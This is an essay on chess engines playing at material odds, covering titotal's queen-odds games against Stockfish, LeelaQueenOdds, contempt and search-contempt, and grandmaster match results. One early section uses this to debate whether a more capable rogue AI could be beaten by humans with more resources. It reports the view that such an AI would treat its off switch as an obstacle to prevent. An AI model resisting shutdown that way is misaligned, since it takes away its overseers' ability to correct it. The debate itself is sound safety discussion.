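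Scoring 90% against an opponent rated 3549 is a performance of about 3900, so the queen seemed to have added 2,800 points to titotal's strength. Conversely, Stockfish without its queen performed like a player rated about 700. That is suspiciously low, because Carlsen, who is hundreds of points weaker than Stockfish on equal terms, should do much better. By Kaufman's 2024 estimate, Carlsen without a queen would be an even match for a 1400-rated player, and so should score about 85% against titotal.

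### The argument about AI

titotal ran the experiment to answer Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, and quotes him as saying that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Miles made a similar comparison in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), a podcast episode, using Go instead of chess. He said he was "guaranteed to lose" to DeepMind's Go program, but only within the game. If you don't like what a Go program is doing, you can turn it off. A general AI could reason about the off switch as well, and would treat your attempt to press it as one more move to prevent. Miles was also reluctant to give examples of what such a system would do, because any particular example would probably be wrong.

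Miles was more tentative in a 2025 interview with Shapira, *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. He said he didn't know how events would go, but that if very capable systems want something, "probably the world ends up with them getting that thing". He also called the danger "very escapable". Neither interview contains the claim titotal set out to refute, that resources make no difference.

titotal's argument runs as follows. Suppose a sufficiently intelligent player could always find a plan that overcomes a shortage of resources. Then Stockfish should reliably beat an amateur at queen odds, and it doesn't. There must therefore be some imbalance that no amount of intelligence can overcome. An AI that turned against people might face such an imbalance if they caught it early, with the world's armed forces against it and its computers still dependent on human-run power supplies. In titotal's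 words, it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile".

The argument does identify a gap in Miles's argument, which is that an agent can reason about an obstacle and still be unable to get past it. For example, Stockfish's calculations included all of titotal's pieces, and it still lost.

titotal also suggested that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a more intelligent rogue one if it had more resources. Kaufman's tests of Komodo against itself support this better than titotal's own games do. Removing one particular pawn cost the engine about 390 rating points, so a much weaker engine could hold its own with an extra pawn or two.

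titotal didn't claim to know how large an advantage people would need. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, because generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. Real conflicts also involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, which titotal thought would all favour the more intelligent side.

The result also depends on the skill of the side with more resources. As a child, titotal often lost at queen odds to a father who played in local tournaments, and titotal explains that you have to understand the game well enough to use an advantage. That is surely part of the reason, but titotal was also playing a human instead of Stockfish, and a strong human may be harder to beat at queen odds.

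### What commenters objected to

LessWrong's moderators highlighted the post, but many comments were critical. Some commenters thought chess was too unlike the real world for the result to matter. Others objected to the choice of engine, and their criticisms turned out to be more important.

Stockfish had never prepared for these games. Its developers' test games rarely include a position with one queen missing and all the other pieces in place. But titotal could adopt a plan designed for odds games. A commenter who had predicted that titotal would win only 1% of games at queen odds admitted overlooking this. The commenter had assumed that titotal would play in the usual way, at a fixed rating of 1100.

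The other criticism was that Stockfish doesn't try to exploit mistakes. It chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't deliberately set traps that a good player would see through. When every move loses against correct play, it chooses moves that delay defeat rather than moves that might confuse the opponent. One commenter who had practised endings against Stockfish noticed that its king often ran away from the action to postpone checkmate for as long as possible, which left its other pieces undefended and made the win easy.

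Strong human players do the opposite. Grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com while deliberately giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game. He kept the position complicated, refused exchanges and relied on his opponents running short of time. Hikaru Nakamura reached 2500 in a similar series. These handicaps were a little smaller than queen odds, because the player got something for the queen and usually disrupted the enemy king's position. In a Hacker News discussion of titotal's experiment, a player with about the same rating said that much higher-rated humans were far harder to beat at queen odds than Stockfish.

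This casts doubt on titotal's claim that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster. titotal hadn't played a grandmaster at those odds, and one commenter expected the grandmaster to win most of the games. titotal had partly recognized the problem, remarking that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing positions an amateur would find difficult.

Several commenters therefore treated the results as a minimum for how well a chess engine could do. One wondered whether somebody could use huge databases of online games to build a version of Stockfish that recognised weak opponents and set traps for them. Others predicted that an engine designed to trick people would do far better.

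### LeelaQueenOdds

They were right. LeelaQueenOdds is a version of Leela that its developers trained to start without a queen and to provoke the kinds of mistakes people make. In a March 2025 message quoted under titotal's post, Kaufman estimated that a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even with it in 5'+3" games when it played White. titotal's blitz rating was 1200, and for a gap that size the formula predicts that titotal would score about one point in 2,400 games. The formula is unreliable for gaps this large, and a slower game would help the human, but it would have to help enormously to bring titotal back to 90%.

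One commenter, rated about 2100 on Lichess, found Stockfish 16 without a rook easier to beat than LeelaQueenOdds without a queen, even though the queen is the more valuable piece. The commenter beat Stockfish on the first attempt, but needed more than 50 games to beat LeelaQueenOdds once when each side had one minute plus one second a move. With three minutes plus two seconds a move, the games against LeelaQueenOdds were competitive.

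Better players were just as surprised. In *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, published on Lichess, a Dutch club player describes hearing about LeelaQueenOdds at a team event. Most of the team had FIDE ratings of 2200 or more, and they laughed at the idea that it might be hard to beat. They took turns playing it at bullet and blitz and lost the first three games. A related program that starts without a knight beat Nakamura 14–2 in blitz when he was ranked second in the world, according to The Spectator.

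In LessWrong's review of 2023 posts, one reviewer wrote that LeelaQueenOdds had "severely undermined" the post's main empirical result. Another agreed that the post was wrong but still liked it because commenters had anticipated engines of this kind. It is still unclear which of the two criticisms of Stockfish mattered more, because Leela's developers gave their engine both practice at the unusual positions and a way of exploiting mistakes.

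### A forecast from piece values

titotal was not the only person to underestimate what an engine could do without a queen. The calculation in an earlier essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, put AlphaZero at about 3500 and used Kaufman's figure of 200 rating points for a pawn. On that basis a missing queen should reduce AlphaZero's strength by about 2,000 points, to 1500, which is 1,000 below a grandmaster rated 2500.

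That gap would give the grandmaster an expected score of 99.7%. In 2025, however, Kaufman thought that in a 5'+3" match against LeelaQueenOdds, an International Master rated 2400 would win and a FIDE Master rated 2300 would lose, which implies that the engine's strength is about 2350. A 2500-rated grandmaster would then score about 70%. The essay may still be right about classical games, in which people have time to find the safest way to use the extra queen, but its estimate of the engine's strength was about 850 points too low for blitz.

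The same arithmetic also fails for titotal's games, but here it overestimates the engine. Taking 2,000 points from Stockfish's 3549 leaves about 1550, and an 1100-rated player should score only 7% against an opponent at that level, but titotal won 90% of the games. No fixed rating deduction for a missing queen could have predicted both results. Without a queen, Stockfish performed at about 700 and LeelaQueenOdds at about 2350. The time controls and opponents differed, but most of the gap must come from how the two engines play when they are behind.

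### How much of the argument survives

titotal's general conclusion, that some handicap is always enough, doesn't depend on the experiment. A lone king cannot give checkmate, so no player can win with one, however skilled. titotal took this for granted before the first game, remarking that anyone could obviously beat Stockfish if it had only a king.

Hardly anyone disputes that a large enough advantage wins, but the argument about AI depends on how large it has to be, and the experiment's estimate was far too low. A human win at queen odds shows only that a queen is enough against that engine at that time control, and each improvement in odds engines has raised the amount of material that a given player needs. Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that engines keep passing the limits he and others had expected. He recalled that ten years earlier the best engine was roughly level with typical grandmasters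 at knight odds in blitz, and that anyone who suggested giving them a queen would have seemed to be joking.

Even experienced players were poor at guessing the limit, although they knew all the rules and could test their guesses in a few minutes. titotal's Stockfish was designed to play with equal forces but started a queen down. An AI in conflict with people might be prepared from the start to act with fewer resources, in which case a safety margin measured against an unprepared opponent would be too small.

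## How does an engine win from a position that correct play would lose?

An engine that starts without its queen loses to correct play whatever it does. If it assumes the best reply to every move, all its moves look hopeless, and it has no basis for preferring the ones a human would find hard to answer. In practice it picks the moves that delay defeat longest, as Stockfish did against titotal.

In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Brunetti and Kaufman (2024) disagreed about which of two losing moves Black should play. One gave up a rook for nothing, and the other kept the rook but let White force checkmate with a hard-to-see sacrifice. Brunetti preferred to give up the rook because Black was lost either way and this at least avoided an immediate mate. Kaufman agreed that both moves lost, but said that giving up the rook was like resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might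 miss the sacrifice, and a 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance.

The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which a missed win leaves the game even.

| Engine's move | Result against correct play | Chance that the human finds a winning reply | Engine's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rooks | Loss | 98% | 1% |
| Complicate the position | Loss | 70% | 15% |

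An engine that assumes correct replies uses only the second column, where the moves are equal. To distinguish between the moves, it needs some model of the opponent's mistakes.

### Unexploitable play and exploiting play

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the choice with rock-paper-scissors. If you pick each option at random a third of the time, nobody can gain an advantage over you, but you also gain nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper would win every round until the opponent noticed and switched to scissors.

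*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off with 43 programs, some of them deliberately weak. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and a program gained a point for winning a round and lost a point for losing one.

| Strategy | Average result against all the programs | Result against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | −9 |
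| Always rock | −610 | −1,000 |
| Greenberg, the best program | +288 | −4 |

Random play breaks even against any opponent in the long run, so the −9 result is due to chance. Greenberg predicts what its opponent will do in many different ways and follows whichever approach has worked best so far. It gains a lot against weak opponents, and no program in the group managed to exploit it, though one designed to beat it might.

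Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, correct play in chess punishes mistakes, because it takes any piece the opponent leaves undefended. But it doesn't involve trying to provoke them. Trying to provoke mistakes is risky in an even position, since a failed trap may turn a draw into a loss. An engine that is a queen down would already lose against correct play, so it can set traps much more freely.

Exploiting a weak opponent can mean taking fewer risks. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for a kind of chess in which players can't see all of the enemy's pieces. In one position, Obscuro is slightly behind and can try a tactic that wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent, but leaves it three points down if it fails. Against a much weaker player, it would probably do better to avoid the gamble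 and win the endgame slowly. Obscuro doesn't try to judge its opponent, so according to the paper it may do less well against weak players than a program designed to exploit them.

### Contempt

Leela's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. It learned from games against itself, so its estimates apply to games between equals. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a contempt setting, which adjusts the three probabilities for a rating gap chosen by the user. The search then looks for moves that do well under the adjusted estimates. When the first public odds bot appeared later that year, its developers set Leela's rating to 3300 and the human's to 2800, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*.

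In practice, the adjusted estimates mainly lead Leela to avoid exchanges, because a crowded board gives a weaker player more chances to go wrong. The Lichess post shows Leela retreating a knight to a clearly worse square instead of letting the opponent trade it. Leela's developers found that the best contempt settings hardly changed with the size of the handicap. This suggested to them that the setting mainly served to produce a reasonable opening and avoid forced exchanges, whichever pieces were missing.

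Avoiding exchanges also makes sense against opponents who aren't human. In a forum discussion, one user said that Leela's odds bots chose the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest, and that this would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, disagreed, arguing that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4 regardless of the opponent. The same reasoning supports titotal's strategy of exchanging everything when ahead. Kaufman added that the odds bots did far better than any normal engine in tests against programs trained on human games, and that their advantage was probably smaller, but still clear, against traditional engines.

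A risky move chosen with contempt may need equally ambitious follow-up moves. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler used Leela's contempt setting to find opening ideas against an opponent rated 400 points lower. He reports in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that when he gave these ideas to Stockfish and Komodo, both played for a worse but defensible endgame. An engine would play the ideas as intended only if it kept assuming that the opponent was much weaker.

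Contempt had two weaknesses. It didn't change the network's first suggestions about which moves to examine, so Leela had to search about 10,000 positions before the setting had its full effect. The network had also learned from ordinary chess and played worse the more pieces it was missing. It played especially badly without a bishop, and seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishop were still there to defend its pawns.

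Even so, contempt made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated in early 2024 that Leela, starting without a queen, played at about 1800 on the Lichess rapid scale. titotal's rapid rating was 1600, so the rating formula predicts that this version of Leela would score about 76% against titotal, who had won nine out of ten games against Stockfish. The estimate is rough, and the engines differ in other ways, but the network had not yet trained on any odds games.

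### Networks trained for odds games

The next improvement was to train the network on the kind of game it would have to play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers took an existing Leela network and trained it further on knight-odds games, in which Leela with contempt started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that this training used between 100,000 and 500,000 games, depending on the network. He thinks that starting from an untrained network would have taken millions.

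The imitators came mostly from Maia, a family of networks that learned to predict the moves of human players at a given rating, and from similar projects. notune, in *LeelaQueenOdds*, used a version of Maia that imitates 1900-rated players to train a queen-odds network. In the training games, the odds-giver always has the same colour. The network therefore learns to play like an odds-giver with one colour and like a human with the other, as a developer explains in the discussion of the millionth game. This lets the search look for moves that a human is likely to answer badly. (When Leela has the other colour in a real game, the software swaps the colours before it consults the network.)

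Because of this training, an odds network estimates who would win if Leela played one side and something like a human played the other, whereas an ordinary network estimates who would win if Leela played both. notune's network rates the starting position without White's queen as completely equal. That may be about right as a forecast of games against the kind of opponent the network trained on, but it is badly wrong as a judgement about correct play, and notune warns people not to use the network to analyse ordinary chess.

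Training also improved the network's initial move suggestions, which contempt had left unchanged, so Leela could find reasonable moves with less searching. Kaufman writes that the specialised networks were "much stronger" than Leela with contempt alone.

As a result, Leela often chooses pawn structures that people rarely see and so don't know how to handle. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes games in which Leela gave a queen for a knight and then aimed for blocked positions, where the human was far ahead but couldn't make progress without giving some material back. Players who beat this version of Leela needed more than 70 moves on average, which is hard to manage in a three-minute game. A regular opponent of the bot that starts without a queen says he often allowed stalemate, which is a draw, in endgames he should easily have won.

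### Search-contempt

The odds networks had one remaining problem, which was that searching too far ahead made Leela worse at odds games. To see why, it helps to know how the ordinary search works. It builds its tree of future positions one at a time. Each pass starts from the position on the board and follows one move after another until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. At every turn, the search chooses the move a from position s with the highest total of

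Q(s,a) + U(s,a)

Q is the average result of earlier passes through that move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. U is a bonus for moves that the search has not yet explored much:

U(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

P is the probability the network initially assigned to the move, N(s) is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. At first the search mostly explores the moves to which the network gave high probabilities. As results accumulate, Q matters more and the search concentrates on the moves that have worked best.

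The search applies this rule to both players. An odds network starts by suggesting replies a human might play, but after thousands of passes the search has found the opponent's strongest reply and spends most of its time on it. The simulated human has become a strong defender with access to all of Leela's calculations. This defender would avoid a trap that would catch most people, so Leela rejects the trap.

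Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced a way to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. On Leela's own turns, the search follows the ordinary rule throughout.
2. On the opponent's turns, it follows the ordinary rule until it has visited that position a set number of times.
3. It then freezes the spread of replies. If a quarter of the visits so far went to a particular reply, that reply keeps a 25% chance on every later pass, however good or bad it turns out to be.
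4. Leela goes on searching for its best answer to each of those replies.

Suppose the limit is 40 visits and Leela is considering a trap. The network expects most people to make a natural-looking capture, so 24 of the first 40 visits go to the capture, 12 to a cautious retreat and 4 to the one reply that refutes the trap. Deeper search shows that Leela would score 80% after the capture, 50% after the retreat and 2% after the refutation. Ordinary search would move nearly all its later visits to the refutation and value the trap at about 2%. Search-contempt keeps the original proportions and values it at 63%. (These numbers are invented.)

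On his project page, *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero* (amjshl), Joshi suggests thinking of the limit as the number of positions the human can search, with a higher limit for a stronger opponent. The published settings for the queen-odds network use a limit of 40 when Leela has White and 32 when it has Black. Leela searches 15,000 positions as White and 12,000 as Black, 375 times the limit in both cases.

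Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent, which he doesn't name.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela's results improved between 100 and 800 positions, then got worse. If these percentages are treated as scores, searching 25 times as many positions lowered Leela's performance by about 80 rating points. The extra calculation would have helped in normal chess, but at queen odds it brought Leela's choices closer to correct play, which was a poor way to beat this opponent. When the simulated opponent's replies were held fixed, Leela used the extra calculation to exploit likely mistakes and won far more often.

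According to Joshi, ordinary search worked best with about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. This is probably because larger handicaps suit weaker opponents, whose moves differ more from the strong replies that a deep search assumes.

The improvement carried over to games against people. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points in online games, and notune estimates 200. The gain in the table is about 160 points at 800 positions. Comparing the best result for each method gives about 370, though the unnamed opponent may have resembled the simulated human more closely than real people do.

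Freezing the replies may not fully solve the problem. Joshi says that with a fixed limit, Leela always gets stronger as it searches more, but his table stops at 20,000 positions. The bots have since moved to a modified version of the method, and in December 2025 one of the developers said that its search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks. The developer suggested having the human-like network run its own small search on each of its turns, without access to the rest of Leela's calculations. The attack on KataGo used a similar technique to simulate KataGo.

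### What exploiting play costs

Leela may play a move that loses immediately to a strong reply if its search assumes the opponent will miss that reply. In April 2025 a player complained that the queen-odds bot sometimes blundered in one move, occasionally right after the opening. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, thought the likely cause was the 40-position limit for the opponent. He said the bot had to assume rather weak play by the opponent to have any chance of winning without a queen. The developers later split the search between the two methods so that some ordinary search would catch most of these blunders.

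Joshi illustrates the downside with a normal game that Leela played against itself with a limit of five visits. The position was level, and a rook move would have kept it level. Leela instead advanced a pawn, because the resulting position looked slightly favourable after five visits. A deeper search rated that position at −0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to an expected score of 9%. An equal opponent would have noticed the mistake, though one that searched only a few positions might not have.

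A trap's success depends on the opponent's strength and style. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested this with team chess. Each side had a strong engine and a copy of Maia that imitated 1100-rated players, and a coin toss before each move decided which one played. One team used a small version of Leela as its strong engine. The other used a program that looked two half-moves ahead and took account of the mistakes each Maia was likely to make. This program scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team scored 66.5%. It succeeded partly by helping its own Maia and partly by giving the opposing Maia positions in which it made worse moves.

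The researchers then replaced the 1100-level players with a Maia that imitated 1900-rated players. Programs designed around the stronger players always won with the weaker ones, but programs designed around the weaker players did not always win with the stronger ones. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the programs designed for weak players took more risks to set traps, which backfired when the stronger Maia didn't fall for them. Programs trained with Maia also lost when it was replaced by a limited version of Stockfish that played at about the same level but in a different style. It seems safer to overestimate an opponent than to underestimate one, and an engine that exploits human mistakes needs a model of which mistakes people make.

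People can also exploit weaknesses in the odds bots, especially if they only want a draw. In July 2025, after Nakamura had lost a match to the rook-odds bot, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo posted three blitz draws against it in the same forum thread as Kaufman. Restrepo, whose Lichess rating was about 2080, blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth, in one game until move 125. Players in the 2026 challenge also found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually repeat moves if it was still far behind, which is reasonable for an engine with little chance of winning.

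### Did training or the model of human error matter more?

The engine practised odds games and learned to expect human mistakes in the same training games, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Several results suggest that allowing for the opponent's mistakes can by itself help an engine a lot. Leela reached a rating of about 1800 at queen odds with contempt and an ordinary network. Search-contempt later added 150 to 200 points by changing only how the search modeled the opponent. In Hamade and colleagues' experiment, the program that looked two half-moves ahead had no training of its own and relied on existing models of the other players.

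Other evidence suggests that training matters. Contempt couldn't correct the network's errors when a bishop was missing, but an odds network could. In July 2025, a new network made the bots stronger in games where Leela started without two or more pieces. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (Kaufman, 2025) estimates the gain at about 100 rating points against programs that imitate humans. The new network had trained on rook odds, yet it played better without two knights or two bishops than the queen-odds network it replaced. A network therefore doesn't need to practise from the exact starting position. This one may have learned something general about playing at a disadvantage, about human mistakes, or both.

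The bots' results also reflect faster hardware, an opening book that Kaufman writes and settings that he adjusts for each handicap. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that separates all these effects. One could do so by repeating Joshi's comparison with three networks: one trained without odds games, one trained on odds games against a strong engine, and one trained on odds games against an engine that imitates human play.

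## How do strong players score against engines built to give odds?

Between March 2024 and March 2026, Leela's odds bots played a string of grandmasters and other strong players. These are the main results:

| Date | Human | Leela starts without | Time control | Score, human first | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5'+3" to 3'+1" | 7–3 | 70% |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15'+10" | 3–15 | 17% |
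| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 10'+5" at first, later 3'+2" | 4½–9½ | 32% |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60'+30" | 4½–3½ | 56% |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3'+2" | ½–8½ | 6% |
| First half of 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | Drawn | 50% |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3'+2" | 2–14 | 13% |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3'+2" | 4½–9½ | 32% |
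| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90'+30" | 9–22 | 29% |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen (human gives a knight) | 3'+1" | 20–14 | 59% |
| March 2026 | Felix Xie | Queen (human gives a knight) | 3'+1" | 25–32 | 44% |

Leela usually moves within a second or two whatever the time control, so a longer game gives extra thinking time only to the human.

### Knight odds, from Navara to Caruana

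Navara, rated 2688, faced the early version of Leela, which used contempt and an ordinary network. The figures in *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) add up to a 93% score for Leela in 1,368 knight-odds games over the previous month, against members of the public who averaged between 2300 and 2400 on Lichess. Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand. He gave himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock.

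Navara won six games, drew two and lost two. After winning the first two easily at 5'+3", he chose to shorten the time control to give Leela a better chance. In the fourth game he couldn't simplify the position, and he ran short of time while still winning. A pawn advance in the centre then broke through. In the sixth he had an extra knight in the endgame, but Leela escaped by stalemate. In the seventh, at 3'+1", he lost on time in a position that had already turned against him. Combined with the breakdown in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Sadler's account implies that Navara scored 2–0 at 5'+3", 4½–1½ at 3'+2" and ½–1½ at 3'+1".

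Lenderman played a version of Leela that used one of the first networks trained for odds games, in an unofficial match that Marcogio9 reported in November 2024. He won two games, drew two and lost fourteen. Leela scored 83%, compared with 33% for Komodo Dragon in its three earlier matches against grandmasters at knight odds.

According to Kaufman, the first player to win six games would win Liang's December 2024 match, and Liang could ask for a different time control after every two games. He lost the match with one win, seven draws and six losses. He lost six and drew four of the ten games at 3'+2", but came out ahead in the four slower games, with one win and three draws.

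Liang's rating was 2687, almost identical to Navara's, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much Leela had improved in nine months. At 3'+2", Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%, a difference of about 430 rating points. The comparison includes only sixteen games, and Navara's careful preparation may explain some of the difference. Leela's team attributed the improvement to the trained network.

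More time did not help everyone equally. Lenderman lost heavily at 15'+10", while a few weeks later an anonymous grandmaster from Israel drew 4½–4½ against Leela at 15'+5".

Benjamin's match was the first at knight odds with a classical time control. Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473 at the time, had advised IBM's Deep Blue team in 1997 and played odds matches against Rybka and Komodo. He won the first two games, lost one and drew five. In the last game, Leela saved an endgame that Kaufman called losing in his posts in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

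After three games, the operators raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 positions a move to 30,000, which took about a second and a half instead of one. Leela then won one of the remaining five games against Benjamin and drew the other four. Kaufman said this improvement could be a coincidence, and it easily could, since Leela was ahead by only one win.

The day after the match ended, Caruana, then second on FIDE's world list, played nine games against the same bot at 3'+2", drawing one and losing eight. He was a far stronger player than Benjamin but had only a few minutes a game. Mario Villanueva, an International Master rated 2454, played 177 games in about two weeks, most of them at 3'+2", and won two.

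### Nakamura's three matches

Nakamura played Leela at three handicaps in 2025. He drew a bullet match at queen odds, then played the knight-odds bot in May. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura meant to play only three games, at three minutes plus two seconds per move. He won the first and lost the next two, then kept playing to try for a second win. After sixteen games he had one win, two draws and thirteen losses, ten of them in a row.

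Nakamura talked to an audience while he played, and Kaufman thought he resigned some games early because a draw no longer interested him. With more stubborn defence, the score might have been 13–3. Other players from the world's top 50 had done worse against that version, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win. The grandmaster David Paravyan needed more than a hundred blitz games to get his first win.

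The rook-odds match followed a few weeks later. Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven, although he played White in eight of the fourteen. Kaufman says Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. He performed 338 rating points below Leela at knight odds and 130 below it at rook odds, so the larger handicap was worth roughly 200 points to him. Part of that gain came from playing White. Leela also ran on a faster graphics card in the second match, which probably made the rook's extra value look slightly smaller than it was. Both samples are small, but they fit Kaufman's view that rook odds is not a much bigger handicap than knight odds.

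Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, the amateur who blocked the position and shuffled his king, then tried to match Nakamura's score. He played fourteen games against the rook-odds bot at the same speed, winning none and drawing five, for a score of 18% compared with Nakamura's 32%. That difference corresponds to a gap of only about 130 rating points. The real gap between them is many times that, but Restrepo was content to draw while Nakamura was trying to win.

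### The Jerusalem event

Most of these matches were informal, and many were fast. Uri Blass organised and partly funded a stricter test on 29 November 2025, when nineteen players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela at a time control of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. According to Leela Chess Zero, there was prize money for draws as well as wins, so that players would take every game seriously. Gathering the players in one room removed the main worry in online games with prizes, which is cheating with a computer. The players generally used real boards and entered each move online only when they were sure of it. One player entered the wrong move when he was about to force a draw, and the organisers gave him the half point.

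Leela had far worse conditions. It played at blitz speed on Kaufman's home computers, one of which handled up to twelve games at once.

Each player had two games against Leela. In the first round, seventeen players received a rook and two lower-rated players received two knights. In the second, the two players who had won at rook odds received only a knight, and one who had lost received two knights. Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average FIDE rating of 2166, so its performance rating was 2321, about the standard of a FIDE Master.

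The result may slightly overstate Leela's strength, because the two first-round winners didn't get a second game at rook odds. Both of them, including the top-rated International Master in the field, lost at knight odds.

In the five games at two-knight odds, Leela won one, drew three and lost one. A computer crash caused one of the draws. Leela's performance rating was only 1743, but three of the games were against children of 12 or 13, who were probably improving faster than their ratings. Kaufman suspects that an established adult would need a rating of about 2000 to score 50%.

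### How the humans lost

A player who starts with an extra rook can make several mistakes and still be winning. Leela usually beat the Jerusalem players by gradually reducing their advantage until one serious error made the game close, then winning as they made further small errors. Obvious blunders were rare. A master with enough time would spot most of the decisive tactics, but Leela kept the board so complicated that its opponents eventually missed something or ran low on time.

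The five winners simplified into endgames they could win, as Navara had done in blitz. One winner had a queen against a rook in the endgame and still needed a long fight to win.

Kaufman also checked the players' Lichess accuracy scores, which are percentages that fall whenever a move worsens the player's position according to Stockfish. Nobody won with accuracy below 97%. Some players drew with accuracy as high as 94%, and some lost with 90 to 92%. Kaufman concludes that beating Leela with an extra rook "requires near-perfection".

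A player who starts far ahead and never loses the lead will almost automatically get a high accuracy score, so winners' high scores partly reflect how the score works. Losers' scores are more informative because they show that a player can start a rook ahead, choose good moves for most of the game and still lose.

At larger handicaps, a human has to make bigger errors to lose. Kaufman wrote in *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026) that at full queen odds a human usually, but not always, has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

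### Testing the break-even rating

Kaufman estimates that an International Master rated about 2400 would score 50% against the rook-odds bot in classical chess. If that is right, the rating formula should predict Leela's score in Jerusalem. Against an average opponent rated 2166, the gap is 234 points and the formula gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−234/400)) = 79%

Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. With so few games, luck could easily move the score by 13 percentage points in either direction, so the result is consistent with the estimate. Splitting the opponents into groups shows where the estimate fits badly. The average ratings in the lower two rows are calculated from Leela's performance ratings.

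| Leela's opponents | Games | Average rating | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31 | 2166 | 79% | 71% |
| Titled players | 17 | about 2290 | 65% | 68% |
| Untitled players | 14 | about 2020 | 90% | 75% |

The 2400 figure fits the titled players' results well, but the untitled players did much better than it predicts. Kaufman says this is normal for the odds bots. Their settings assume an opponent good enough to score 50%, so they often allow an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly for them, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline.

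The Jerusalem figures don't support that explanation very well. The untitled players drew 3 of their 14 games, a smaller share than the titled players' 5 of 17. Even if Leela had won those three games, it would have scored 86%, still short of the prediction. Underrated opponents seem a likelier reason, because 12 of the 17 rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23. Luck is another, since the group played only 14 games.

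At knight odds, Kaufman puts the classical break-even rating at about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. Benjamin's match is a better check on this than the Jerusalem event, which offers only two games as evidence. His 56% score implies a break-even rating of about 2430 against Leela. A month later the bots began using search-contempt, which added an estimated 150 to 200 points in online games. If it helped as much in a match like Benjamin's, the break-even rating would have risen to between 2580 and 2630.

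### What thinking time is worth

To measure the effect of time, Kaufman compared the Jerusalem results with 59 games that grandmasters from the world's top 50 had played against the rook-odds bot, mostly at 3'+2". Leela won 39 of those, drew 11 and lost 9. Its opponents' average rating was 2714, giving it a performance rating of 2909. In classical chess its performance rating was 2321. Leela played at blitz speed in both cases, so on these figures the extra time improved the humans' performance by about 600 rating points.

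The usual estimate for the effect of time in ordinary chess is about 500 points, and Kaufman infers that time matters more in odds games. But the two groups of opponents were very different. If you count only the titled players in Jerusalem, against whom Leela performed at 2417, the difference falls to about 490. The evidence that time matters more in odds games therefore depends on the weaker players, whose ratings are the least reliable.

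Another of Kaufman's estimates points to a similar total. He had suggested that Nakamura would be about even with the knight-odds bot at 10'+5". Another forum user objected that Nakamura would then have to gain 338 points from a modest increase in time. In the same thread as Guier (2025), Kaufman agreed that tripling the time was worth only about 200 points, but he thought the match would still be close because Nakamura had resigned some games too soon.

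In a 40-move game, 3'+2" gives each player a little over four minutes, 10'+5" about thirteen, and 90'+30" nearly two hours. The slowest control allows 25 times as much time as the fastest, which is almost three triplings. At 200 points per tripling, the difference is about 590 points.

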